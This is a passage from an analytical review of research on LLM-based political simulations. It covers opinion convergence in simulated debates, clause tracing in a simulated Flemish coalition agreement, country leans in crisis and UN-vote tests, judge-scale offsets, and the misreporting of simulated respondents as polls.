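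*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) measured the two causes separately in three small open models. Each agent on a grid received its four neighbours' answers, "yes" or "no", and then gave its own, with no topic to discuss. The groups often reached near-agreement, but mainly because the models were biased toward one of the two words. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the fitted values imply that an agent would still answer "yes" about 94 percent of the time when all four neighbours had answered "no".

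Agents with something to argue about may influence one another more than these did. But the result shows why a simulation needs a comparison in which the same agents answer repeatedly without seeing one another's answers. If they reach the same agreement that way, then, as De Nobili argues, agreement among a hundred agents is no better evidence than one agent answering a hundred times.

### What holds for current models

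*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, November 2026) includes this comparison and uses much newer models. In the study, groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, the agents answered six questions, three worded for subsidies and three against, which gave a score from −1 to +1. In one experiment, five personas strongly supported subsidies, including a climate scientist who considered them a moral necessity, and five strongly opposed them, including the head of a taxpayers' union.

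Without discussion, every persona stayed on its own side for all 20 rounds, whichever of the five models played it. Discussion changed that for some models but not for others. Spread in the table is the standard deviation of the ten opinions at the end:

| | Spread without discussion | Spread after discussion | Average move without discussion | Average move after discussion | Still on own side after discussion (%) |
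|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60 |

The two camps stayed furthest apart in the debates simulated by GPT-4.1, the oldest of the five models, where supporters of subsidies became more extreme, moving from +0.67 to +0.91. With Claude Opus 5, most of the disagreement disappeared. Brockers and colleagues had found the smallest opinion changes in their more capable models, but here opinions changed most in two of the strongest models. Choosing a newer or more capable model therefore does not protect against this loss of disagreement.

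When Claude Opus 5 played personas with milder descriptions, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, they converged as much without discussion as with it. Without discussion, their spread fell from 0.47 to 0.14. When GPT-4.1 played the milder personas, the spread rose to 0.60 without discussion, and discussion brought it back down to 0.34. With Opus 5, then, repeated questioning is enough to make mild personas lose their distinct views, while committed personas lose theirs mainly through discussion. A researcher who only checks that the personas answer correctly before the debate will miss both problems.

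It is less clear that these models pull debates to the left. The study's main measures are how far opinions moved and how far apart they ended, and neither shows which side gained. For three of the six models used with the milder personas, including Opus 5, the best description was an equation in which agents average the group's opinions with their own starting point and have no separate attractor. Gemini's agents did have an attractor in most runs, but it was at −0.29, on the side that opposes subsidies, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a general left lean.

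The models' own values don't seem to change much over long exchanges. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios in four stages and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok's average was slightly conservative, but its scores varied too much between scenarios for the average to be clearly different from zero. Between the first stage and the last, the scores rose by an average of only 0.61 points. A model's default stance must be stable to act as a fixed attractor, but these scenarios didn't test whether a persona with opposing views would be drawn to it.

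When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated the group discussion on the four-day working week, the models ranked in nearly the same order by how much disagreement survived. This suggests that the loss of disagreement comes from the model and isn't specific to electric cars. However, both questions are about economic policy, and the researchers ran each experiment only three to five times. A harder test of the newer models would be gun violence and racism, the topics on which older models pulled simulated Republicans furthest from their starting positions.

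## Simulated negotiations between parties and between states

Unlike debaters, negotiators give up some demands to win others, so the model's lean can affect the result even if no simulated negotiator changes its views. For example, a green party might give up its carbon tax for a vague promise while its partner keeps every tax cut, and both may still hold the views they started with. To find a skew in a negotiation, a researcher has to check whose demands made it into the final agreement.

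### A coalition agreement traced clause by clause

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. The real government consisted of the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the centrist CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

Each of the three parties is played by its own trained version of one open model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers split each manifesto into passages and had Gemma turn every passage into a citizen's question, an answer in the party's voice, and a second answer that was either evasive or argued from an opposing ideology. They trained each version to give the party's answer and then to prefer it to the second one. During the talks, each party also retrieves up to five relevant passages from its own manifesto, which are meant to stop it from conceding its core promises.

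Van Mulders and colleagues simulated coalition talks on all 22 policy areas of the Flemish government, and repeated the whole simulation three times. The parties state their positions on a topic. A formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks in Belgium, then mediates by drafting an agreement and revising it over four rounds.

Another language model, Qwen3.6 27B, then traced each clause of the final text back through the parties' opening statements to their manifestos. It also judged whether the clause appeared in the agreement that the real parties signed in 2019:

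| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses (%) | In the real agreement (%) | Partly (%) | Absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manifesto, intact | 43.7 | 13.9 | 38.9 | 47.2 |
| A manifesto, weakened | 13.7 | 4.5 | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Several parties' demands, merged | 13.7 | 14.2 | 44.7 | 41.1 |
| An opening statement but no manifesto | 6.8 | 5.6 | 35.2 | 59.2 |
| No source | 22.1 | 4.0 | 20.7 | 75.4 |
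| All clauses | 100 | 9.9 | 35.9 | 54.2 |

More than a fifth of the clauses had no source. Many were invented details such as budgets and percentages, including a target of 1.15 percent of national income for education.

To measure each party's influence, the researchers gave it three points for every demand that survived intact, two for every weakened one and one for every merged clause it contributed to. N-VA averaged 40.0 percent of the points, CD&V 31.8 and Open Vld 28.2, and the parties ranked in that order in all three runs.

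The parties' ranking depends partly on the weights. An intact demand earns three points and a merged clause earns one, so a party with ten intact demands beats a party with 20 merged clauses by 30 points to 20. If every clause counted equally, the second party would win. About three-quarters of N-VA's points came from intact demands, so equal weights would probably shrink its lead. A clause on animal welfare also counts as much as one on education.

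It's hard to say whether 40 percent is too much or too little for N-VA. The party held half of the coalition's 70 seats, so a share proportional to seats would be 50 percent. But a majority required 63 seats and the smallest partner had 16, so any of the three parties could have brought the government down, and by that measure each deserved a third. The best benchmark would be the real agreement, with its clauses traced to the manifestos and scored in the same way. Van Mulders and colleagues only checked whether simulated clauses appeared in the real agreement, so their comparison doesn't show which real clauses the simulation missed or which party had won them.

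### Can the mediator tilt the result?

Training data can probably skew simulated negotiations. In early tests, Van Mulders and colleagues used an ordinary Gemma model as the formateur, and it favoured the moderate parties even when they told it how much voting power each party had. They give no figures. To correct this, they used the version of Gemma trained on N-VA's manifesto and instructed it to act as a neutral broker.

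That replaces one possible bias with another, because a model trained to argue for N-VA now writes the agreement. Some advantage for N-VA is realistic, since by convention the largest party leads the talks. But N-VA's lead could come from its size, its role as formateur or the formateur's training, and the published runs can't separate these effects. Running the same talks with a formateur based on CD&V's version, and again with the ordinary model, would show how much of the 40 percent depends on which model writes the agreement.

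A mediator can also favour powerful parties instead of moderate ones. Van Mulders and colleagues describe PoliCon, a test built from 2,225 European Parliament records, in which untuned models drafted compromises that favoured the dominant parties. If the largest party is not moderate, the two tendencies oppose each other, and a result may look fair only because they cancelled out.

### How much does the bargaining add?

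Just under 46 percent of the simulated Flemish clauses had at least a partial counterpart in the real agreement. Some manifesto promises would have matched even without the four rounds of talks, and an earlier study suggests that there could be many of them. Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, compared the manifestos of 12 governing parties in six European countries with the coalition agreements they signed between 2011 and 2013. The share of a party's statements that ended up at least partly in the agreement ranged from 21 percent for the smaller Portuguese partner to 78 percent for Ireland's Labour Party. Clauses drawn at random from the winning parties' manifestos might therefore have matched about as well as the simulated ones. The comparison is rough because the countries differ and GPT-4 labelled the earlier data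 without human checks.

Moghimifar and colleagues also simulated the bargaining. Two agents discussed one manifesto statement at a time for up to three rounds. An agent could support the statement, oppose it, propose a new wording, or accept something it had opposed in exchange for a demand of its own. The researchers then scored how well the result predicted whether the real agreement included each statement fully, partly or not at all. A perfect prediction scores 100, and random guessing would score about 30.

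Averaged over the 12 parties, GPT-3.5 scored 46.5 with structured bargaining, 46.3 with free-form bargaining, and 45.7 when it guessed what would happen to each statement without any negotiation. The structured version also had an advantage because its agents received feedback on how closely their results matched the real agreement. Moghimifar and colleagues conclude that simulating the process improves on simple classification, but a gain of less than one point is hardly evidence for that.

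Their score can't reveal a political skew either, because a simulation that kept too many of one party's demands could score the same as one that kept too few. *Digital Pantheon* is a clear advance here, since it at least records which party each clause came from.

### The same act by different countries

When the negotiators are states, the model may also judge the same act differently depending on who commits it. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested seven open models for this with 5,600 pairs of prompts. Each prompt describes a violation of international law, such as the bombing of an apartment building, and asks the model to classify it, rate its severity, or defend one of the two countries. The second prompt in the pair swaps the countries and changes nothing else. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compares the two answers and scores the difference from 0 to 3 on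 each of five dimensions:

- framing, or how loaded the language is
- severity, or how serious the harm sounds
- argumentation, or how thoroughly the answer argues each side
- normative reasoning, or which legal standards it applies
- attribution, or how directly it assigns responsibility

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the total score means little by itself. When the researchers reworded only the opening line of a prompt and didn't swap the countries, the answers still differed by 2.5 points out of 15. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added another 1.2 points. The more useful measure is how much more the answers differed for these countries than for invented or uncontested ones. That gap was positive for every model. It was between 0.5 and 0.9 points for the American and European models, 1.3 for MiniMax-M2.7, and 1.7 and 2.1 for two Qwen models. Framing contributed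 most to the gap.

Much of the Qwen result comes from answers that disputed the scenario for only one country. In one example, Qwen's answer for Yemen included the objection that the country's forces could not drop a 2,000-pound bomb, but its answer for Saudi Arabia did not. Such an objection makes the two answers uneven, but it may also be correct.

The clearest preferences were for Israel over Iran, South Korea over North Korea, Ukraine over Russia and the United States over China. The table shows how often the judge found the first country favoured, as a percentage of the pairs in which it found either country favoured. The last two columns cover a smaller sample that the judge scored with the countries' names visible and then hidden:

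| | All pairs | Sample, names visible | Sample, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel over Iran | 89 | 87 | 64 |
| South Korea over North Korea | 89 | 84 | 65 |
| Ukraine over Russia | 86 | 82 | 72 |
| United States over China | 76 | 79 | 54 |

With the names hidden, the preference for the United States nearly disappeared. The judge may have been biased about the two countries, or it may have needed the names to recognise a real difference. The sample has only about 30 pairs per row, so these changes are uncertain. The judge also showed preferences between invented countries, favouring Aurelia over Ferrum in 76 percent of pairs, the same share as for the United States over China. I would give little weight to any but the largest preferences.

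These directions combine all seven models, so they don't show which model favours which country. The Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China, but the published results don't show whether they favoured China. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that models favoured particular national accounts of historical events and reacted to swapped country labels.

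*Poli-Bias* tests legal analysis in a single answer, with no bargaining. A mediator that describes one side's attack more harshly than the other's would start the talks on unequal terms, but nobody has measured how much that difference would affect the final deal.

### Country leans in simulated crises

Crisis simulations are closer to negotiation because the model chooses what a state does next. Their results mix a lean toward particular countries with a general readiness to escalate. To separate them, suppose a model advises escalation in a share e(A) of cases when country A is acting, and e(B) when country B is acting in the same scenarios. Then

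general tendency = (e(A) + e(B)) / 2

country difference = e(A) − e(B)

A model that escalates 30 percent of the time for country A and 10 percent for country B has the same average escalation rate as one that escalates 20 percent of the time for both, but only the first treats the countries differently.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2024 to advise states in 400 scenarios written by experts. When given only two options, three of the models advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time, but none did so for China, Russia or India. The result was similar when the researchers kept only the scenarios shared by all five countries.

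*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer test by the same group, produced different results. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions on nuclear policy. In crises, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when North Korea was acting, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest rate among the nine nuclear states. Averaged over the states, the rate ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, so the choice of state mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

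The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first mostly concerns conventional force and the second concerns nuclear weapons, and both are consistent with a model that reproduces each state's reputation. In a small follow-up in which models could reject all the options, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences a bias. A simulated North Korea that threatens more often than a simulated America may be accurate. But the crises were invented, so there is no record of how these states would have acted and no way to tell whether a gap of 21 points is too large.

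The answers also varied between runs. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer in all five runs only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run of a simulated crisis is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves, and even weaker evidence of how the states would behave.

### Do models escalate or compromise?

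Early war games suggested that language models tend to escalate conflicts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which eight invented countries interacted over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer models in charge of opposing states in nuclear crises. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, the models reduced their violence under pressure but never made a concession or withdrew. In simulated debates, by contrast, opponents often drift toward the same position.

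Other results look more cooperative. When asked whether to join or keep an agreement, every model in the 2025 benchmark advised cooperation more than three-quarters of the time. In the nuclear benchmark, the models almost always rejected building nuclear weapons, but GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 percent of the time. Gemini also chose "no escalation" in crises more often than any other model. One kind of question is therefore not enough to classify a model as generally aggressive or conciliatory.

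The list of options also affects what a model recommends. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three models that usually advised the United States and Britain to use it. When Jensen and colleagues added a third option, threatening force, Gemini mostly chose that. Some of the apparent preference for compromise may just be a preference for the middle option.

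Comparisons with human players are rare. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six then-current models on four exercises that groups of MBA students had already played, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

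Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops, but the test procedure may be a simpler explanation for the difference. The students discussed the first round's results before making their second-round choices, whereas the published prompt asks the model for both rounds in one answer, for every country at once. The model apparently had no information about what the students had done.

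The models chose harsher actions in the second round, as the students also tended to, but explained them in terms of stability and cooperation. Solopova and colleagues describe this reasoning as de-escalatory. But their most common category, which covers about a third of the explanations, includes deterrence and the balance of power as well as avoiding escalation, so the explanations in it aren't necessarily de-escalatory.

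The students weren't experts, but an older study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which *AI Arms and Influence* also describes, compared models with national-security specialists in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the specialists and barely responded to differences between opponents. It is unclear whether this is true of models from 2026.

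Differences between models can also be mistaken for differences between countries. *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier study of abstract strategy games in which Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it hurt them. If one company's model played Russia and the other's played Ukraine, the result would depend partly on which model played which country. Rerunning the talks with the models swapped would reveal this effect.

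### Votes at the United Nations

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions adopted by the UN General Assembly since 1946. The models saw the text and had no country to represent. Chupilkin placed them on the same scale as real states, using a method that infers each voter's position from who votes with whom. On resolutions adopted since 2001, all four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek was closest to France.

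It would be easy to read this as hostility to the United States. But the models differed enormously in how often they voted yes to anything, and the counts allow a simple check. The United States opposed 2,104 of the resolutions that both Beijing and Moscow backed. A model that leaned against the United States should support these more often than the rest:

| | Support when the US opposed and China and Russia supported (%) | Support for all other resolutions (%) |
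|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 86 |
| DeepSeek | 36 | 39 |

All four models supported them less often. GPT-5, at least, votes differently from the United States mostly because it will approve almost any adopted resolution. Many of these resolutions open with aims that few would reject. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2 with the United States opposed. Chupilkin likewise suggests that the models respond to humanitarian and multilateral language and do not necessarily share Russia's or China's reasons.

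In another test, built on Security Council records, models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia, according to Jensen and colleagues. So a model can look close to Russia in one UN test and biased against it in another. Giving the model a country to play is more useful for simulation. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) has models vote as particular members of the Security Council on real draft resolutions, so each simulated vote can be compared with the real one. Most of the real votes are already public, though, so a model may have memorised them.

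### Where a lean toward a country comes from

There is much less evidence about negotiations than about elections. The Flemish simulation can be compared with only one real agreement, and most of the crisis tests have no real outcome for comparison. The evidence for a link to training text is weaker still, because none of these studies counted how a training corpus portrays each country, as Ceron and colleagues did for left and right, and then traced the effect of that imbalance on a negotiated result.

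The most direct evidence on the source of country leans comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which compared base and post-trained versions of seven open models by having them choose between countries in 28 pairs. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted toward their developer's country or region. Bladon and Bent conclude that the lean begins in post-training rather than pretraining. The prompt's language also affected the results, as Mistral, a French model, favoured France only when prompted in French.

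As with party politics, though, a base model's erratic answers to forced choices can hide a real lean, so post-training may have revealed some of these leans instead of creating them. Hidden leans would not explain why the seven models shifted toward different countries if all of them had learned from the same web text. But Chinese and French developers may well use more text in their own languages, so the difference could still come from pretraining.

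Chupilkin's results don't fit the home-country pattern well, since the three American models ended up furthest from the United States and DeepSeek was closer to France than to China. The two studies used different models and different tasks. In one, the models chose between countries, and in the other they judged a text. Testing the same base and post-trained models on both tasks would show whether the findings really conflict. Researchers would then have to use those models in simulated negotiations, swapping the countries between runs, to learn whether a lean toward one country changes the deal.

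## How skewed results are read and misread

Interpreting simulated output can add its own errors. In many of the debate and crisis studies, another language model scores the output before any person sees a result.

### A judge with an off-centre zero

*PoliticsBench*, which put eight models through political role-play, tested its judges on three control texts. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the judges gave a clearly left-leaning text an average of +50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a deliberately balanced one +15.5. A model that wrote like the balanced text would therefore appear to lean left. Claude's average of 24.8 would shrink to about 9 if measured from 15.5 instead of zero, although one balanced text is not enough to establish where the centre is.

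The researchers used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because in early runs these had leaned furthest right, furthest left and near the middle, respectively. Agreement among them was high, between 0.84 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But agreement can't show that the judges are centred, because three judges who each added 15 points to every text's score would still agree perfectly.

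The judges' politics may not even be the cause. They score ten traits from 0 to 20, and the benchmark subtracts 10 from each score, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left, with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" counts as right, with a weight of −1. A text with the most nuance possible, no certainty and middling scores on everything else would get

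0.875 × 10 + (−1) × (−10) = 18.75

without expressing a single left-wing view. Balanced texts tend to be nuanced and uncertain, so the scale alone could produce an offset of about this size, and changing the judges wouldn't remove it. In the trait-by-trait results, these two traits supply 6.7 of Claude's 27.6 points to the left and 7.7 of Grok's 17.8 points to the right. Part of the political gap between the two models is a difference in how sure they sound.

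Several checks can catch such problems. Control texts show where a judge puts the centre, provided people on both sides agree that the balanced texts are balanced. *PoliticsBench* suggests reversing the scale and pairing each scenario with its mirror image, such as a right to refuse service on religious grounds and a duty to serve regardless of faith. Hiding names, as Abboud and colleagues did with countries, shows whether a judge's verdict depends on who acted.

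Using language models from several families as judges can expose a bias peculiar to one family, but not a bias that all the families share. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) therefore advise against relying only on language models to evaluate the work of language models. Human coders have political views too, so a study should recruit coders from both sides and report each side's scores separately.

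How much an offset matters depends on the claim. If a judge adds the same amount to every statement's score, a finding that simulated Republicans moved one point during a debate is still sound, but a finding that the debate ended left of centre is not.

### Memory that passes for skill

A model that simulates a past election may have learned the result from its training data. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) told GPT-3.5 Turbo's personas that "Today is November 3, 2020", which was election day, but the model had learned from text written after that date, and the prompt doesn't remove what it learned. The model may also have learned how each group voted, because post-election articles describe that as well as the total.

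Asking the model directly for the result, as Neruda and colleagues did with the Czech election, can reveal that the result was in its training data, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that it wasn't. It is safer to record the forecast before the vote, as Verasight did for the 2026 midterms.

The prompt can also contain part of the answer. Simulated voters in *PoliticalSim* receive the previous election's vote shares and district seat counts, and their profiles include the party they habitually support. A model can produce a plausible result from this information with little understanding of politics.

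Researchers remember past results as well, and can adjust a simulation until it matches. Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at the University of Bern, found that a small number of design choices can dramatically change how closely a silicon sample matches human data, according to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* Suppose a researcher tries three models, four prompts and three settings, which makes 36 versions, and each has a 5 percent chance of landing within a point of the known result by luck. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

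1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84 percent

Real versions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the best version can't tell whether it did well through luck or skill. Aaru, a company that sells simulated respondents, published a report with the consultancy EY that gives two examples of a simulation beating a survey. Silver Bulletin, a newsletter about polling and forecasting, points out that neither was a prediction made in advance.

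### Correct totals and correct winners

Errors in different groups can cancel, and the cancellation may fail as soon as someone uses the simulation elsewhere. Take an electorate with two age groups:

| | Share of voters (%) | Real Republican vote (%) | Simulated Republican vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| Younger | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 49 |

The simulated total is exactly right. But if a campaign applies the same simulated voters to a district where older people cast 80 percent of the votes, the simulation gives a Republican share of 57 percent, when the real share is 52 percent. A Republican campaign might also give up on younger voters, believing that 25 percent of them support it when 40 percent do.

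Correcting one property of a simulated public may not correct the others. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), labelling the two ends of a left-right scale made the political divisions among simulated people more realistic but did not restore the missing variety.

Picking the right winner in a few elections is weak evidence too. Kang cites "3/3 winner accuracy" for the Korean presidential elections, alongside average vote-share errors of 2.1 to 13.3 points. A simulator that picks the right winner with probability p gets three out of three with probability p³. At p = 0.29 that is about 2.5 percent, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval, so a perfect record over three elections is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 percent. The simulator would need 17 correct winners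 in a row to raise that lower limit above 80 percent. The contests would also have to be independent, and states voting on the same night are not.

Counting correctly predicted winners also ignores which candidate the wrong predictions favoured. In the simulation of the 2024 election by Duan and colleagues, all four wrong predictions favoured Kamala Harris. If each were equally likely to favour either candidate, all four would favour the same one one time in eight, so the errors in vote share are better evidence of a skew.

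The day before the 2024 election, Aaru's forecast had Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. Cameron Fink, one of the company's founders, said afterwards that the results were "within margin of error". A margin of error measures the chance error in drawing a random sample of people, so it does not account for a skew that all the simulated voters share.

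One election can't show whether a forecast close to 50 percent was good. Three days before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru gave Harris a 50.5 percent chance of winning and Silver Bulletin gave her 48.2 percent. Trump's win was only about 1.05 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's forecast as under Aaru's.

### Taking the model's reasons for the voters' reasons

Simulated voters often explain their choices, and the explanations read like interview answers. During Britain's 2024 general election, the polling company Ipsos created AI personas from demographic data on five constituencies. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* lists the large impact of local candidates' statements as a key finding, with four out of five personas switching to a candidate from a party they had not previously preferred. Ipsos warns that the personas can't fully replicate human decisions and are most useful in early creative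 work. The University of Surrey's *CAQDAS Webinar Summary* nevertheless presents the project's output under the heading "Insights about the general election".

British voters may well care about a candidate's local ties, but many never see statements like those Ipsos gave its personas to read. A researcher could remove the local ties from a statement and ask the personas again. If their votes stayed the same, the explanation would be wrong even about the model. If they changed, the researcher would know that local ties affect the model's votes, but would still have to ask real voters what affects theirs.

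The model's explanations are more useful for diagnosing the simulator. Kang searched them to find out why simulated Koreans had neglected the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo. That question is about the model, so the model's text can help answer it.

Simulated respondents may never give some of the reasons real voters have. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that in the early experiments he had heard about, developers could not get simulated respondents to be as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. A campaign that reads only the polite simulated objections could miss the hostility that is losing it votes.

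Simulated debates can be misread in a similar way. The debate experiments showed that the model alone can make simulated opponents converge, and *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that agreeable models can produce "artificial consensus". A party that sees such convergence may mistakenly conclude that real voters would accept a compromise after talking it over.

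In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024), simulated focus groups kept repeating opinions and soon stopped producing new ones. Researchers who run real focus groups often stop when further sessions yield no new themes. A simulated group could reach that point early because the model stops producing new themes, and the researcher might think the public has no others.

### What defenders say simulations are good for

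The more careful defenders don't claim that simulations replace polls. Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that the two are different tools and that other data probably wouldn't beat asking people how they will vote. He thinks his system could help with tasks such as modelling turnout. He also argues that academics' failures don't prove that a better-funded system, which averages predictions from several models and prompts, would fail. His argument is reasonable, and he shared a comparison in which his method reproduced survey results better than an academic method did. But buyers still need a test on questions whose answers the company has never seen.

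Piloting a questionnaire is the most convincing use of simulated respondents. Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the core uses of AI in surveys, but they accept them for finding ambiguous wording, excessive length and faulty rules about which question comes next. A person can confirm these problems by checking the questionnaire, and a fault such as a loop in the question order will affect real respondents too.

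Generating hypotheses is also fairly safe as long as someone then tests them on people. According to an essay from the Harvard Ash Center, a model can give plausible answers on topics nobody has polled and often predicts the public's responses at least as well as a human political expert, though without any guarantee of accuracy. Nate Silver objects that a model won't detect a new shift of opinion in a group that pollsters rarely reach, such as young Black men who voted for Trump. This is a serious problem for campaigns, which pay for research largely to find such shifts.

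Researchers can also use simulations to explore mechanisms. Novelli and colleagues suggest running the same simulated group many times while changing one thing, such as the moderator's style, to see which conclusions depend on it. Kang puts the cost of simulating 5,000 voters at about 25 cents, cheap enough to ask what would happen if a candidate withdrew. The answer is hard to check if the candidate stays in the race, because there is no real result to compare it with. Kang describes the output as the model's vote given a person's demographics, whereas a poll measures what voters say they intend to do.

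### Rules for a party's simulated focus group

*Fake Plastic Voters* sets out when a party could use a simulated focus group. The purpose matters most. If the party wants to see how people form and defend political views by talking to one another, Novelli and colleagues require a group of real people led by a person, however low the stakes. Models are too agreeable, drift out of their personas and suppress minority views. If the party wants to compare messages or stress-test a strategy, a simulation can help, on conditions that become stricter as mistakes become more costly:

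| How the party uses the result | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning | A rough shortlist of messages | Personas invented by a model, or preferably ones based on real data |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Scheduling, allocating resources | Personas based on real data, with people helping to correct the assumptions |
| High-stakes decisions | Paid advertising, targeting voters | Human correction, plus live groups or experiments before launch |

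Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an imaginary campaign that tries three messages on simulated swing voters. Message A does best and C gets little interest. Live groups then respond most strongly to B, and their doubts about A differ from those of the simulated voters, so the campaign chooses B. Both sets of results are invented, so the example shows how to apply the rules but isn't evidence that they work.

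The example also reveals a gap in the rules, since real voters apparently never hear message C. Live groups can catch a bad message that did well in the simulation, but they can't correct the error when the simulation rejects a good one. If the model's default stance made C look weak, the party would never find out. Testing one randomly chosen rejected message with the live groups each time would show how often this happens.

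The rules are also based on the assumption that personas built from real data deserve more trust. In the American evidence, adding real information about respondents improved some simulated totals and worsened others. A party would do better to measure its tool's error on the kind of question it wants to ask.

Novelli and colleagues also worry that a faction within a party could commission simulations until one produced the result it wanted, which they call "results shopping". They propose that one team commission the simulation and another interpret it, that someone have the power to demand a human focus group, and that outsiders audit high-stakes uses. They would ban some uses, including simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party and tuning messages to discourage people from voting.

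Novelli and colleagues also warn that staff who rely on simulations for several campaigns may gradually lose the ability to interpret real conversations, for example to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. They base this on research into automation in general and have no data from political parties.

### When a simulation appears as a poll

In March 2026, the American organisation Heartland Forward released *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a simulation by Aaru. According to the release, nearly 60 percent of "respondents" reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The respondents were computer agents, so the figure was a model's estimate, although it was worded as personal testimony.

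According to a note at the end of the release, Aaru simulates thousands of individuals and its approach is not subject to bias. The evidence on simulated voters contradicts the second claim. Axios used the release to report that most people trust their doctors and nurses, but didn't mention the simulation. It later added an editor's note and a clarification, as Weatherby and Recht recount in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*. The trust figures were 52.6 percent for physicians and 52.1 percent for nurses, so a three-point error could turn either majority into a minority.

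AAPOR's members changed their professional code that June. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and says researchers should not use "poll", "survey" or similar terms for data created by AI. Researchers who include AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion must identify those cases, explain how they produced them and report the number of human responses. Notes on an earlier draft, AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), give transparency about methods and the authenticity of the data as the reasons.

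Under the new code, the Heartland Forward release could not be called a poll. Samples that mix people and AI agents are less clear, because the code defines "poll" as implying that people are the *primary* source of the data. The Public Sentiment Institute, which Silver Bulletin classes as an amateur pollster, combined 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents, so agents made up 23 percent of the sample. If the agents were 10 points off in one direction, they would move the total by 2.3 points. The code requires the pollster to disclose the mixture but seems to let it call the result a poll. AAPOR also has no authority over a simulation company that ignores the code.

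Poll aggregators can be stricter. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) excludes both fully simulated and mixed samples from its averages. Averaging works because different polls make partly different mistakes. If k polls each have a typical error of s, and any two polls' errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is

s · √(r + (1 − r)/k)

If ten polls each have a typical error of 4 points, their average is typically off by about 1.3 points when the errors are unrelated, but by 3.6 points when the correlation is 0.8. Real polls share errors too, as the midterms showed. Simulations that rely on the same few models and the same public text probably share more, and some of them use earlier polls as input. FiftyPlusOne fears a loop in which polls and simulations feed into each other and no longer reflect what the public thinks.

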